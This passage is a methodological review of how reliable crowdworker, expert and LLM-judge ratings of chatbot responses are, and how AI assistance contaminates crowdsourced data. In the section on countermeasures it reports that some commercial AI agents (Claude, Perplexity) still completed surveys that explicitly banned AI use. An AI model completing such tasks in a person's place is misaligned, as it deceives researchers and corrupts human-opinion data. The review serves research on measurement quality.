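| Quality | Joko's chatbot conversations | AB-ReDial |
|---|---|---|
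| Relevance | 0.612 | 0.526 |
| Overall impression | 0.572 | 0.321 |
| Understanding | 0.496 | 0.318 |
| Task completion | 0.482 | 0.346 |
| Interestingness | 0.375 | 0.209 |
| Efficiency | 0.289 | 0.226 |
| Interest arousal | 0.226 | 0.247 |

Workers can check relevance against what the user asked for, but whether a reply is interesting depends more on the reader. Efficiency is an exception, because agreement was low even though the definition was fairly concrete (whether the system suggested something that matched the user's interests within the first three interactions). Workers could answer only yes or no, so a borderline case could produce complete disagreement. They may also have disagreed about what counts as a match.

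Reliability varied less between qualities in Meng and Chen's ratings. The ICC for an average of three ratings was highest for whether the model's behavior suited the situation, at 0.65, and lowest for how well it expressed conscientiousness, at 0.56. With 180 dialogues, that gap could partly be due to chance.

Social qualities are not always hard to rate. One rater's reliability for rapport was 0.15 in Müller and colleagues' study and about 0.65 in *Multimodal Rapport Estimation in Real-World HRI*. The robot study combined several questions into one rapport score, which averages out some of the error in individual answers, while Müller and colleagues used a single question. The robot conversations may also have varied more in rapport. Answers to the robot study's questions were highly consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of how closely answers to the questions on one scale agree)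 of 0.95. The questions may all have measured rapport, but a halo effect would produce the same result. The agreement between annotators is therefore better evidence that they could recognize rapport.

Müller and colleagues found that humanness had the lowest reliability of their 18 qualities, and they take this as a sign that outsiders struggle to judge it. But everyone in those dialogues was human, so there may have been little difference in humanness to detect. Workers could agree much more if half the recommenders were chatbots.

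## Comparisons with experts, and disagreement that is not error

Raters who agree can still be wrong, like the five crowdworkers who all preferred confident tax answers. Researchers check whether reliable ratings are also accurate by comparing them with an outside standard, usually experts' ratings. This works well only if the experts agree with one another, and they often disagree about chatbot responses.

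### Crowdworkers and experts on empathy

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared crowdworkers, experts and LLM judges on 200 conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. The conversations came from four datasets, 50 from each, with 21 rating questions in total, such as how far the supporter validated the other person's emotions. Three of the paper's authors served as experts: two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. Between one and 11 crowdworkers rated each conversation, and the researchers averaged their ratings.

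They measured agreement between pairs of experts using quadratic-weighted kappa. They then compared the crowd's average rating and the ratings of an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the median of the three experts' ratings.

| Question (dataset) | Two experts (median pair) | Crowd and experts | LLM and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions (EPITOME) | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Exploring the person's feelings (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
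| Communicating understanding (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Making the person feel understood (Perceived Empathy) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Median of all 21 questions | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Kumar and colleagues give the crowd's median correlation with the experts as 0.20 in their discussion, but the 21 published values have a median of 0.33. Noise alone is unlikely to explain a correlation as low as 0.33. If the crowd and the experts had been judging the same thing, the reliability of the crowd's averages would have to be as low as about 0.14 to produce it. Even for humanness, the least reliable quality in Müller and colleagues' study, the average of three raters would have a reliability of about 0.29.

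The LLM's 0.60 came from an easier comparison than the experts' 0.58, because the median of three experts contains less noise than one expert's rating. A fourth expert as reliable as these three should reach about 0.68 against that median. The LLM's prompt also included examples that the experts had scored. The LLM did badly on dismissed emotions, which a company would particularly want to detect in a chatbot that offers support.

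The crowd gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers gave supporters credit for good intentions. In one conversation, a supporter replied that everyone wishes things were different. The experts found the reply dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everybody has. One crowdworker agreed, but three others saw it as validating emotions, encouraging the person to say more, or showing understanding.

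It is less clear that the experts were right. Most of the questions in the Perceived Empathy dataset are about how a response would make the person with the problem feel, and for six of these questions, that person's own ratings were available. The crowd's median kappa with these ratings was 0.33, compared with 0.11 for the experts. Kumar and colleagues caution that both the crowd and the people seeking support may have scored generously out of politeness. Kappa tends to be higher when raters score at similar levels, so shared generosity could raise it even if the two groups preferred different responses. Still, a person's own rating is a better standard than an expert's for whether she felt understood.

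### Bias that averaging cannot remove

Suppose each rating combines the response's true quality, a lean that the whole crowd shares toward certain responses, and an individual error. The error variance of an average of k ratings is then:

error variance = V(shared) + V(individual) / k

Adding raters reduces individual error but leaves V(shared) unchanged. Suppose the variances are 0.3 for true quality, 0.2 for the shared lean and 0.5 for individual error. Going from 3 raters to 100 then increases reliability from 0.75 to 0.99, because the ICC includes the shared lean in the variance between items. The correlation with true quality rises only from 0.67 to 0.77, which is almost its limit.

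A bias that raises every score equally does less harm because it does not change the chatbots' ranking. It matters only if the team uses the absolute scores.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that averaging did not close the gap between the crowd and the experts. Their data are a weak test, because EPITOME had one crowdworker per conversation and Lend an Ear had a median of three. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides a better test, because 123 people rated each of 350 conversations for safety. Removing 19 of them for careless work left 104 ratings per conversation, enough to make individual error small. An in-house safety expert also labeled each conversation, and a pool of five experts verified the label. The crowd's majority differed from the expert label on 34 percent of conversations. In 30 percent, the expert label was "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe", and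 in 4 percent the reverse happened.

Some of this gap may come from the majority rule. If 45 of 104 people consider a conversation unsafe, the majority label is still "safe", although a safety team might want to act on 45 warnings. A lower cutoff would catch more of the conversations the experts flagged, but it would also produce more false alarms. The 34 percent therefore doesn't show how much the crowd and the experts disagreed about which conversations were worse.

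### Students, crowdworkers and developers

In *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2024) tested whether the choice of raters changes the results of a chatbot comparison. They used ABC-Eval, a set of 400 conversations between students and four chatbots. The 46 students who had the conversations rated them, as did 32 crowdworkers from the company Surge. Eight other students and three chatbot developers rated some of them. Each group gave Likert ratings and also chose between pairs of conversations, using the same definitions of eight qualities.

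Krippendorff's alpha for the Likert ratings was low both within and between groups:

| Raters compared | Overall quality | Average of all eight qualities |
|---|---|---|
| Two crowdworkers | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Two developers | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Two outside students | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Crowdworker and developer | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Crowdworker and outside student | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Crowdworker and student who had the conversation | 0.23 | 0.20 |

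On overall quality, crowdworkers agreed with developers about as well as with one another. If both groups were judging the same thing, their expected agreement would be about √(0.29 × 0.61), or 0.42. The observed agreement was 0.33, so most of the disagreement was probably noise. Across all eight qualities, the expected agreement was 0.37 and the observed was 0.21, which suggests that the groups also differed in what they looked for. These estimates are rough because the developers' agreement with one another was measured on only 25 conversations.

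Finch and colleagues then measured the gaps between chatbots in standard deviations. On the Likert scale, the average gap between two chatbots was 0.61 for developers and between 0.35 and 0.39 for the other groups. They attribute the developers' larger gap to expertise, but much of the difference could be statistical. Less noisy ratings produce larger standardized gaps, and if the crowdworkers had agreed with each other as much as the developers did, their gap of 0.39 would have been about 0.52. The developers also rated fewer than half of the conversations, which makes large gaps more likely to appear by chance.

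Apart from the developers, the groups' Likert gaps seldom differed by more than 0.2. Finch and colleagues consider 0.2 minor, but it is about half the typical gap between two of these chatbots. The groups differed more when choosing between conversations. For overall quality, the average gap was 0.14 for crowdworkers, 0.36 for the students who had chatted and 0.69 for developers. The study therefore gives good reason not to compare one chatbot's score from students with another's from crowdworkers. It can't show which group was right, and three developers are too few to represent expert opinion.

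### An LLM judge and the average crowdworker

Sturgeon and colleagues compared their LLM judge, OpenAI's o3, only with their 468 crowdworkers. The workers gave each of the 900 responses an average of 5.2 ratings. Alpha was 0.320 between one worker and the mean of the others, and 0.583 between o3 and the mean of all the workers.

An alpha of 0.320 implies a single-rater reliability of roughly 0.2. The average of five ratings would then have a reliability of about 0.57, and noise would limit even a perfect judge's correlation with that average to about 0.75. The o3 judge came fairly close to that limit and predicted the crowd's average better than another crowdworker would have, but it could have done so by making the same mistakes as the crowd.

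When Sturgeon and colleagues read cases where o3 and the workers disagreed, they tended to side with o3. But they had written the rubric that o3 applied, so this mainly shows that o3 followed their definitions. They also found that four LLM judges agreed with one another, with pairwise alphas of 0.72 to 0.80, but LLMs may share a bias as crowdworkers do. Sturgeon and colleagues recommend using raters with relevant expertise, such as teachers to rate whether an assistant encourages learning.

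### When experts disagree too

Expert ratings may not be a reliable standard either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses on eight qualities after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Their single-rater ICCs ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, about the same as those of Müller and colleagues' Prolific workers. They disagreed more about responses to suicidal users than about those concerning attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

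Interviews explained some of the differences. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for how well they made the chatbot's limits clear. This psychiatrist gave high scores only if the chatbot explicitly reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional. A colleague was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Of the 170 responses that this colleague gave a 4, the stricter psychiatrist gave 163 a 2, so the average for those responses would be 3, which neither psychiatrist thought was right.

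The paper argues that better measurement can't resolve such differences, which seems too pessimistic in this case. A team could ask the psychiatrists separately whether the response discloses that it came from an AI and whether it suggests professional help, and they would probably agree on both. They would still disagree about how much each one matters, but the team could then decide that openly instead of averaging the ratings.

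Clinicians also differed sharply in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), which collected safety ratings from three clinicians for each of 90 simulated conversations. In the most common kind of disagreement, 27.5 percent of the 229 recorded, one clinician chose "Best Practice" and another chose "High Potential for Harm". Those ratings are too far apart for a team to treat the disagreement as minor.

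Disagreement between a crowd and experts is therefore the strongest evidence of crowd error when the experts agree with one another. In Kumar and colleagues' study, pairs of experts agreed well about whether a supporter explored the other person's feelings, with a median kappa of 0.76, so the crowd's 0.51 suggests that it missed something. The experts agreed less about whether a supporter communicated understanding, with a median of 0.29, so the crowd's 0.37 is no reason to distrust the crowd.

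### The case for accepting disagreement

Some researchers object to treating disagreement as a fault. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses the word "variation" instead of "disagreement", which implies that the different views can't all be right. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *Agreement is overrated*, argue that people read the same text differently because of their background knowledge, education and ideas about language. Forcing raters to agree could lead developers to ignore differences among real readers. They propose reporting correlation alongside agreement to show whether raters follow a consistent pattern even when their scores differ.

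One example is a set of 5,822 image descriptions that three experts scored from 1 to 4. Fleiss' kappa, an agreement coefficient for several raters, was only 0.52. But when the experts disagreed, the second usually scored higher than the first, and the third higher than the second. Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which measures whether raters put items in the same order, was 0.98.

The example makes their point, but the two coefficients exaggerate it. Fleiss' kappa, like Cohen's, gives no credit for near misses. Gamma is very lenient, because it ignores every pair of items that either rater scored equally:

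gamma = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / (pairs in the same order + pairs in opposite orders)

Suppose two people each rate ten responses yes or no. One says no once, and the other says no five times, including to that same response. Gamma is 1.00, while Cohen's kappa is 0.20. If the first person had instead said no only to a response that the second person said yes to, gamma would be −1.00. Amidei and colleagues found a gamma of −1.00 for two judges in another of their datasets, on a question with a two-point scale.

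Their advice is good even if gamma is a poor way to follow it. On a Likert scale, reporting ICC(C,1) beside ICC(A,1) serves much the same purpose. However, neither correlation nor consistency can identify all legitimate disagreement. If one worker likes jokes and another hates them, their ratings may not correlate even though both are sincere.

### Raters' backgrounds and safety ratings

If disagreement reflects people's experiences, their backgrounds should help predict their ratings. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, tested this on all 1,340 DICES conversations, which include the 350 with expert safety labels. In each conversation, people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The 252 raters, from the United States and India, gave about 101,000 overall ratings of safe, unsure or unsafe, or 60 to 104 per conversation.

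In one conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 23 Black raters, 70 percent considered this unsafe, compared with 36 percent of the 25 White raters. The history of lynching is an obvious explanation. But with groups this small, chance alone could produce a 34-point gap in a handful of the 350 conversations they rated, so one example can't establish a general difference.

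Homan and colleagues fitted models with a separate effect for every rater and every conversation, and added race or ethnicity, gender, age and education. Race and gender had no clear effects on their own, but some combinations of the two did. The model estimated that East Asian women were 53.5 percent less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to do so than White raters. Indigenous raters responded most strongly to severity. Their estimated chance of choosing "unsafe" rose from 20 percent for conversations that experts considered benign to 53 percent for extreme ones, compared with a rise of 11 percentage points for White raters. Only ten raters were Indigenous, so this result needs repeating with more people. The paper gives opposite directions for the effect of age, so that result is unusable.

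The raters' backgrounds and the phase of data collection together accounted for about 28 percent of the variance in the model. This figure overstates the role of background, because the phases covered different conversations and had some of the largest effects. Adding all these factors to a model that already had rater and conversation effects increased the variance explained only from 58.8 to 60.4 percent. Much of what background predicts is therefore already captured by each rater's general tendency to call things unsafe. In *PluriHarms* (2026), raters' traits and prompt features together explained about 31 percent of the variance in harmfulness ratings, but the interactions between them were small. *Who and What?* (2026) describes the wider evidence on background as mixed.

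A team can use these results to recruit a more varied group, but shouldn't use demographics to guess an individual's opinion. Screening out raters who often disagree with others can also remove people with sincere minority views. Homan and colleagues used frequent disagreement as one of several warning signs, but inspected each case by hand before removing 31 raters.

### Telling a different view from a careless answer

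Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they still need better ways to separate sincere beliefs from rater error. A real difference of view should appear again when the same person rates the same response later, while a random click shouldn't. Repeat ratings can therefore divide the remainder in the usual model into lasting preferences and slips:

rating = overall mean + item effect + rater effect + rater's preference for this item + slip

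One worker's two ratings of a response share that worker's severity and preference as well as the item effect, and differ only because of slips. Two studies with the same single-rater ICC can therefore have very different problems:

| Study | Correlation between two workers | Correlation between one worker's repeat ratings | Variance from lasting personal differences | Variance from slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
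| A | 0.30 | 0.70 | 40% | 30% |
| B | 0.30 | 0.35 | 5% | 65% |

Study B needs better screening or clearer questions. In study A, workers mostly know what they think, and the team has to decide whose preferences it wants to measure. Comparing the workers' average ratings would show how much of the 40 percent comes from some workers rating more harshly than others.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a similar model that separates an item's difficulty, an annotator's lasting tendencies and variation between occasions. They also offer a test of whether a task behaves as if it has one true answer or a different one for each person. They found evidence of every type of variation when they applied the model to a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. But repeat ratings can't reveal an item that misleads everyone in the same way,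 because people repeat a shared mistake as reliably as a correct answer.

Consistency doesn't prove that a worker understood the question, because the worker may have misread it both times. Workers may also remember their first answers, so the team should leave some time between ratings and mix in other responses.

Repeat ratings can also show that some disagreements between raters were never firm. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. The correlation between their scores rose to 0.678, higher than either annotator's correlation with their own earlier scores. The largest initial disagreements changed most. Extreme differences tend to shrink on a second attempt by chance alone, but lasting differences of opinion would have kept the two annotators' scores apart.

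The team can test differences between groups without asking the same people to return. It can randomly split each group in half, calculate the gap between groups on every conversation in each half, and check whether the gaps in one half predict those in the other. Careless clicking would not produce matching gaps. A multilevel model can test this more efficiently if it includes effects for raters, conversations, groups, and each group's response to each conversation.

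The data that Homan and colleagues used also allow a stricter test. Two pools of 96 raters, with only 13 people in common, rated the same 990 conversations. Researchers could remove the 13 shared raters, allow for the pools' different mixes of countries, and check whether group differences found in one pool recur in the other. A difference that recurred among different raters would be hard to attribute to carelessness.

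## Studies of AI use among crowdworkers

Repeat ratings help separate sincere preferences from slips, but a worker who asks the same language model both times will also look consistent. Researchers found signs of both AI-assisted workers and automated agents on Mechanical Turk in its last years. On Prolific, each was at about 1 percent or less in the broadest measurements.

### People who get AI to write their answers

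*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gave the first well-known estimate, that 33 to 46 percent of Mechanical Turk workers had used a language model to summarize a text. A few weeks later, in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) had 168 Prolific workers summarize medical abstracts and estimated that about a third had used a language model. They chose summarizing because it is laborious for people and easy for language models, so these figures are weak evidence about other kinds of work.

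Estimates from ordinary surveys are lower, at least on Prolific. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025. They flagged people who admitted to using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it, 8 percent of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7 percent of 49 on Mechanical Turk. With only four people flagged on Prolific, the true rate there could be anywhere from about 2 to 19 percent. On Mechanical Turk, about 41 percent of participants had closely related internet addresses, so they may not have been 49 separate people, and some who said they had used AI may have been clicking at random. The gap between the platforms is still far too large to be due to chance.

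Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, found a similar figure for Prolific in a larger sample. They compared 928 people's keystrokes with their submitted answers and found that about 9 percent had submitted text they could not have typed themselves. Some of that text may have come from another person rather than a chatbot.

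Of the 100 researchers with crowdsourcing experience whom Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed, 44 had noticed AI-written answers in their data, though this figure doesn't show what share of answers AI wrote. Their most common clues were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 28 of the 44. Speed may be a poor clue. The people Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, although the difference was not statistically significant. More than half of the 44 researchers excluded the suspect answers, but six kept them without any special treatment. Nine of the 155 people who completed the researchers' survey admitted to using generative AI for parts of it.

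### Software that takes the place of a person

The largest study of agents is Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues' *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), which covered 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. An automated check flagged 11 to 16 percent of responses on Mechanical Turk and no more than 1 percent on any other platform. Even the flagged responses probably didn't come from language models. They were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, but when the researchers had three AI chatbots take the survey, the chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure. Simple scripts, which have filled in surveys for decades, are a more likely source.

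Prolific had a stake in the result. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the company funded the study, built the detection tool and employs two of the authors. The lead author told Retraction Watch that in a pilot, the tool had correctly identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown in 2025 that AI could complete online surveys, objected that outside researchers can't check the tool. His objection is fair. The tool might also miss other kinds of agent, since the pilot used only five.

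A video check also suggests that few Prolific respondents are AI agents. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study by Çelebi and colleagues in which 98 percent of Prolific respondents passed the check, while agents passed it only 17 percent of the time. Even if every failure came from an agent, agents would make up only about 2.4 percent of respondents (0.02 / 0.83). This estimate assumes that any agents on Prolific were no better at the check than the agents tested, which may not stay true for long.

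Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that completing one survey from a link is much easier than keeping up a believable account on a platform for months. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is useful. Westwood's experiment showed what agents can do and did not measure how many are taking part.

### AI help with clicking a rating

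Most of this evidence comes from surveys or written answers, while workers who rate chatbots mainly click. AI saves much less effort on a click than on a paragraph, so the rates of AI use found in writing tasks may not apply to rating tasks.

Some crowdworkers who use AI to write may still answer multiple-choice questions and rating scales themselves, and do so carelessly. Only 67 percent of Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users correctly answered a multiple-choice comprehension question, compared with 91 percent of the other participants, although all three chatbots the researchers tried got it right. However, 41 of the 46 suspected users were on Mechanical Turk, while nearly all the participants not under suspicion were on Prolific, so the gap may reflect a difference between platforms. Asher and colleagues provide better support, because all their participants were on Prolific. The people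 they flagged gave less consistent answers on questionnaire scales.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, directly measured AI help with clicked answers. They obtained the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and looked for conversations that took place during a study. They then used a language model to classify whether ChatGPT had supplied any of the answers. The records covered 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026.

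ChatGPT had helped with 7,100 of the submissions, or 1.00 percent, with no detectable increase over the period. In 52.6 percent of those, or about 0.5 percent of all submissions, it helped with what the researchers call bounded answers, which include ratings but also choices, numbers and exact words. Help was often brief. Forty percent of the assisted submissions contained a single exchange with ChatGPT, and in the rest the exchanges typically spanned less than a third of the time spent on the study. In the earlier example of 125 workers who rate 20 responses each, about one worker would get help from ChatGPT, perhaps with only a few ratings.

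The average is 1 percent, but the risk varies between studies. Twenty-one of the 408 people accounted for 64 percent of the assisted submissions, so a study that recruited several people like them would be much worse affected. Assisted submissions were also more common in longer and better-paid studies.

The true rate could be higher or lower. It could be lower because people who use ChatGPT every week are probably more likely than other workers to use it in a study. It could be higher because about three-quarters of the 408 also used other AI services, which the researchers couldn't see. Volunteers may also have had less to hide, since only 767 of the 2,884 people who qualified for the original project donated their histories. The researchers found that people who later declined to share their Prolific records used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed, but this check didn't cover people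 who never donated a history.

Asking workers whether they use AI is a poor substitute for checking their ChatGPT histories. Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers, and 11 percent of those asked directly said they had ever used AI to help with a study. An indirect method that concealed individual answers gave 14 percent. In the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers, the rate was 68 percent. About 63 percent of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly. If 68 percent of those weekly users had used AI in a study and nobody else had, the overall rate would be about 43 percent. The 408 were experienced workers, which may explain part of the gap between the survey and the histories, but probably not all of it.

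### What shared AI answers do to the ICC

Scripts that click at random lower the ICC, as careless workers do. Workers who copy a language model's ratings can raise it, because their errors are not independent. If the model overrates long responses, everyone who copies it will overrate the same ones.

Suppose that a rating which a person makes unaided has an item variance of 0.3 and an individual error variance of 0.7, which gives the ICC of 0.30. A rating copied from a model has the same item variance, plus an error variance of 0.5 that all copies share and 0.2 that varies from copy to copy. Two ratings of the same response have the shared error in common only if both come from the model. If a is the share of ratings that come from the model, this happens with probability a², so:

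single-rater ICC = 0.3 + 0.5 × a²

The table shows the results for an average of five ratings. "Human opinion" is the average rating that an unlimited number of unaided people would give. The LLM judge uses the same model as the workers.

| Ratings from the model | Single-rater ICC | Reliability of the average | Correlation with human opinion | Correlation with the LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
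| 0% | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| 1% | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| 40% | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.87 |

If the model produced every rating, the averages would have an excellent reliability of 0.95 but would track human opinion less well than before. At the 1 percent that Sehgal and colleagues measured, the effect is negligible.

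The rows in between are more worrying for teams that use human ratings to check an LLM judge. When 10 percent of ratings come from the model, the ICC hardly changes, but the judge's correlation with the ratings rises from 0.45 to 0.53. The ICC rises only when the same response has at least two copied ratings, whereas a single copied rating moves the average closer to the judge's score. A normal ICC therefore can't rule out an inflated correlation.

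AI suggestions can strongly influence the labels that crowdworkers choose. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), Prolific workers labeled the themes in 200 quotations from community discussions, some with labels suggested by GPT-4 and others without. Only 8 percent of GPT-4's labels were chosen by all five workers on a quotation when they saw no suggestions, compared with 38 percent when the labels appeared already highlighted. GPT-4 also seemed much more accurate when the researchers scored it against workers who had seen its suggestions as text. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false labels, rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its answers had not changed. These workers saw the suggestions openly and could reject them, so the experiment doesn't measure how often workers seek out such help themselves.

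A model's ratings would be no use for finding out what people think of a chatbot, because they would show which responses the model scores highly. This would be true even in cases where the model's ratings might be better than a careless worker's.

### Countermeasures and how they performed

The choice of platform has the strongest evidence behind it. Gordon and colleagues found few agents outside Mechanical Turk. They also found that the quality of human answers varied widely between platforms, and that this variation mattered several times more than agents or AI help. Platforms that recruit their own members did best. These platforms cost more per response but the least per good response.

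Platforms also check who their members are, but most descriptions of these checks come from the companies or people connected with them. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) quotes Prolific's advertisement for "100% human, ID-checked participants". Verasight, a survey company, claims to verify its members' phone numbers and match their details against public records. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) points out that nobody has independently tested such measures against people trying to defeat them. Even a perfect check that a real person owns an account would not show that the person chose the ratings.

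Instructions not to use AI are easy to add and seem to help a little. Veselovsky and colleagues tested them on 720 Prolific workers. A direct request lowered estimated AI use from 27.6 to 24.0 percent, and adding a measure that made the text harder to copy lowered it to 15.9 percent. But among workers who wrote their own summaries, those who got the direct request included less of the essential information. In Xu and Malkin's study, the number of people flagged on Prolific fell from four in 50 to none, which could easily be chance. Instructions had a clearer effect on commercial agents, which Xu and Malkin tested in February 2026. Claude completed 17 of 30 ordinary surveys but none of the 30 that asked for no AI, while Perplexity's completions fell from 21 to 7. Gemini refused every survey, though newer versions of all these agents may behave differently.

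Blocking copy and paste had mixed results in Xu and Malkin's study on Mechanical Turk. They estimated that at least 27.5 percent of people may still have used AI, and 29.4 percent gave irrelevant or one-word answers. They recommend allowing copying and recording it.

Behavioral records are less informative when workers only click, because there is no typing to examine. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* describes a rating task in which the researchers banned AI, blocked browser agents and flagged anyone who copied the text of an item. Copying does not prove AI use, since a worker may want to look up a word. Other signals are even weaker. Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users clicked about as often as other people, and switching between browser tabs produced many false alarms.

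Workers currently have little financial reason to avoid AI. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, researchers approved 99.6 percent of the AI-assisted submissions, about the same share as for other submissions. Among the assisted submissions whose ChatGPT conversations showed that the study had banned AI, researchers had made a payment decision on 60, and they approved all of them. Because a few people account for most of the AI use, Sehgal and colleagues recommend that platforms track warning signs for each worker across many studies, which no single research team has enough data to do.

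A team can also look for AI use in the ratings themselves, but ordinary checks based on agreement may favor workers who use AI. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) studied Prolific workers' preference ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4, for 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4's ratings predicted a person's ratings better than one expert's ratings predicted another's, so a worker who copied GPT-4 could look more reliable than an expert.

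The researchers propose having a language model rate the same items, then scoring workers on how well they agree with one another beyond what the model's ratings would predict. They tested this method by replacing some workers with simulated ones that copied GPT-4, clicked at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. When comparing a real worker with a simulated one, the method scored the real worker higher 85 percent of the time, compared with 65 to 70 percent for four other methods. The test favored the method because the researchers detected copying with GPT-4, the same model the simulated workers had copied.

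Using this method to exclude individuals would be risky. A sincere worker whose taste matches the model's gets a low score, and removing such people would make an LLM judge seem to agree with the public less than it does. Where AI use is rare, false alarms would also far outnumber real cases. Suppose the method caught four in five AI users and wrongly flagged one in five other workers. In a study of 125 people with one AI user, it would flag about 25 honest workers.

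## Audits of what published papers report

Readers can judge a set of ratings only if they know who gave them and how the researchers checked them. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined how often NLP papers provide this information. It covered 1,603 papers published from 2018 to 2025 at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body. The papers described 2,667 annotation tasks, in which people labeled, rated or wrote text. In just over half of these tasks, people evaluated model output. Most of the others produced datasets.

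### How a language model read the papers

The researchers had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fill in a form with 26 categories for each task, such as the number of raters and whether they were trained. To test the model, 12 academics filled in the same form for 72 tasks from 41 other papers, then resolved their disagreements. Krippendorff's alpha, averaged over the categories, was 0.606 between the model and the agreed answers, and 0.585 between two people working independently.

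This comparison favors the model, because settled answers contain fewer errors than one person's answers. Against the people's original answers, the model's alpha was 0.602, but its answers matched theirs exactly 74.8 percent of the time, compared with 79.2 percent between two people. The model's lead in alpha also depends on one category, the raters' country of origin. Papers rarely report this, so alpha between people was −0.052 even though they agreed 89 percent of the time. Without that category, average alpha is 0.604 for the model and 0.612 for people.

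The model was therefore about as good as a person overall, but it was worse at finding the values of agreement coefficients, with an alpha of 0.603 compared with 0.897 for people. The audit is good evidence of broad patterns but weaker evidence of exact percentages. The percentages may also be too favorable, because the researchers searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "human evaluation" and so were more likely to miss papers that barely mention their raters.

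### What papers leave out

The counts in the audit's appendix give these shares of tasks:

| Detail reported | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the raters came from | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Total number of raters | 49% | 68% | 63% |
| Number of raters per item | 69% | 63% | 65% |
| Whether raters were paid | 37% | 63% | 56% |
| Exact pay | 18% | 32% | 28% |
| Guidelines full enough to repeat the task | 20% | 40% | 34% |
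| Training of raters | 13% | 21% | 19% |
| Filtering of ratings or raters afterward | 28% | 24% | 25% |
| An agreement coefficient | 34% | 42% | 40% |

Reporting of pay and guidelines improved most. Papers became slightly less likely to report the number of raters per item, which a reader needs for the Spearman-Brown formula. Some researchers probably trained or filtered their raters without mentioning it, so a missing detail doesn't prove that they skipped a step.

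Only 47 percent of tasks in the audit came with a description of the raters' expertise. Kunilovskaya and colleagues count expertise as reported for 86.5 percent because they include the 40 percent of tasks that the model judged to need no special expertise. Among crowdsourced tasks, the share with reports of screening workers rose from about half to about 70 percent. As a share of all tasks, it fell from 24 to 18 percent because crowdsourcing itself fell from 47 to 25 percent.

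Some of the 60 percent of tasks without an agreement coefficient had only one rater per item or asked people to write text, so there may have been nothing to calculate. The appendix lists an agreement value as reported for more than 99 percent of tasks, which must be a coding error, since most tasks had no coefficient. The audit has almost no information on ICCs because its form grouped them with other less common measures and did not record their values. Together, these measures appeared in about 7 percent of tasks.

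Throughout the period, papers gave fewer details about raters who evaluated models than about raters who helped build datasets. Part of this gap is reasonable, because one of the quality controls in the audit was a procedure for settling disagreements, which researchers don't need if they average the ratings. Averaging doesn't explain why papers on model evaluation also left out recruitment and pay more often.

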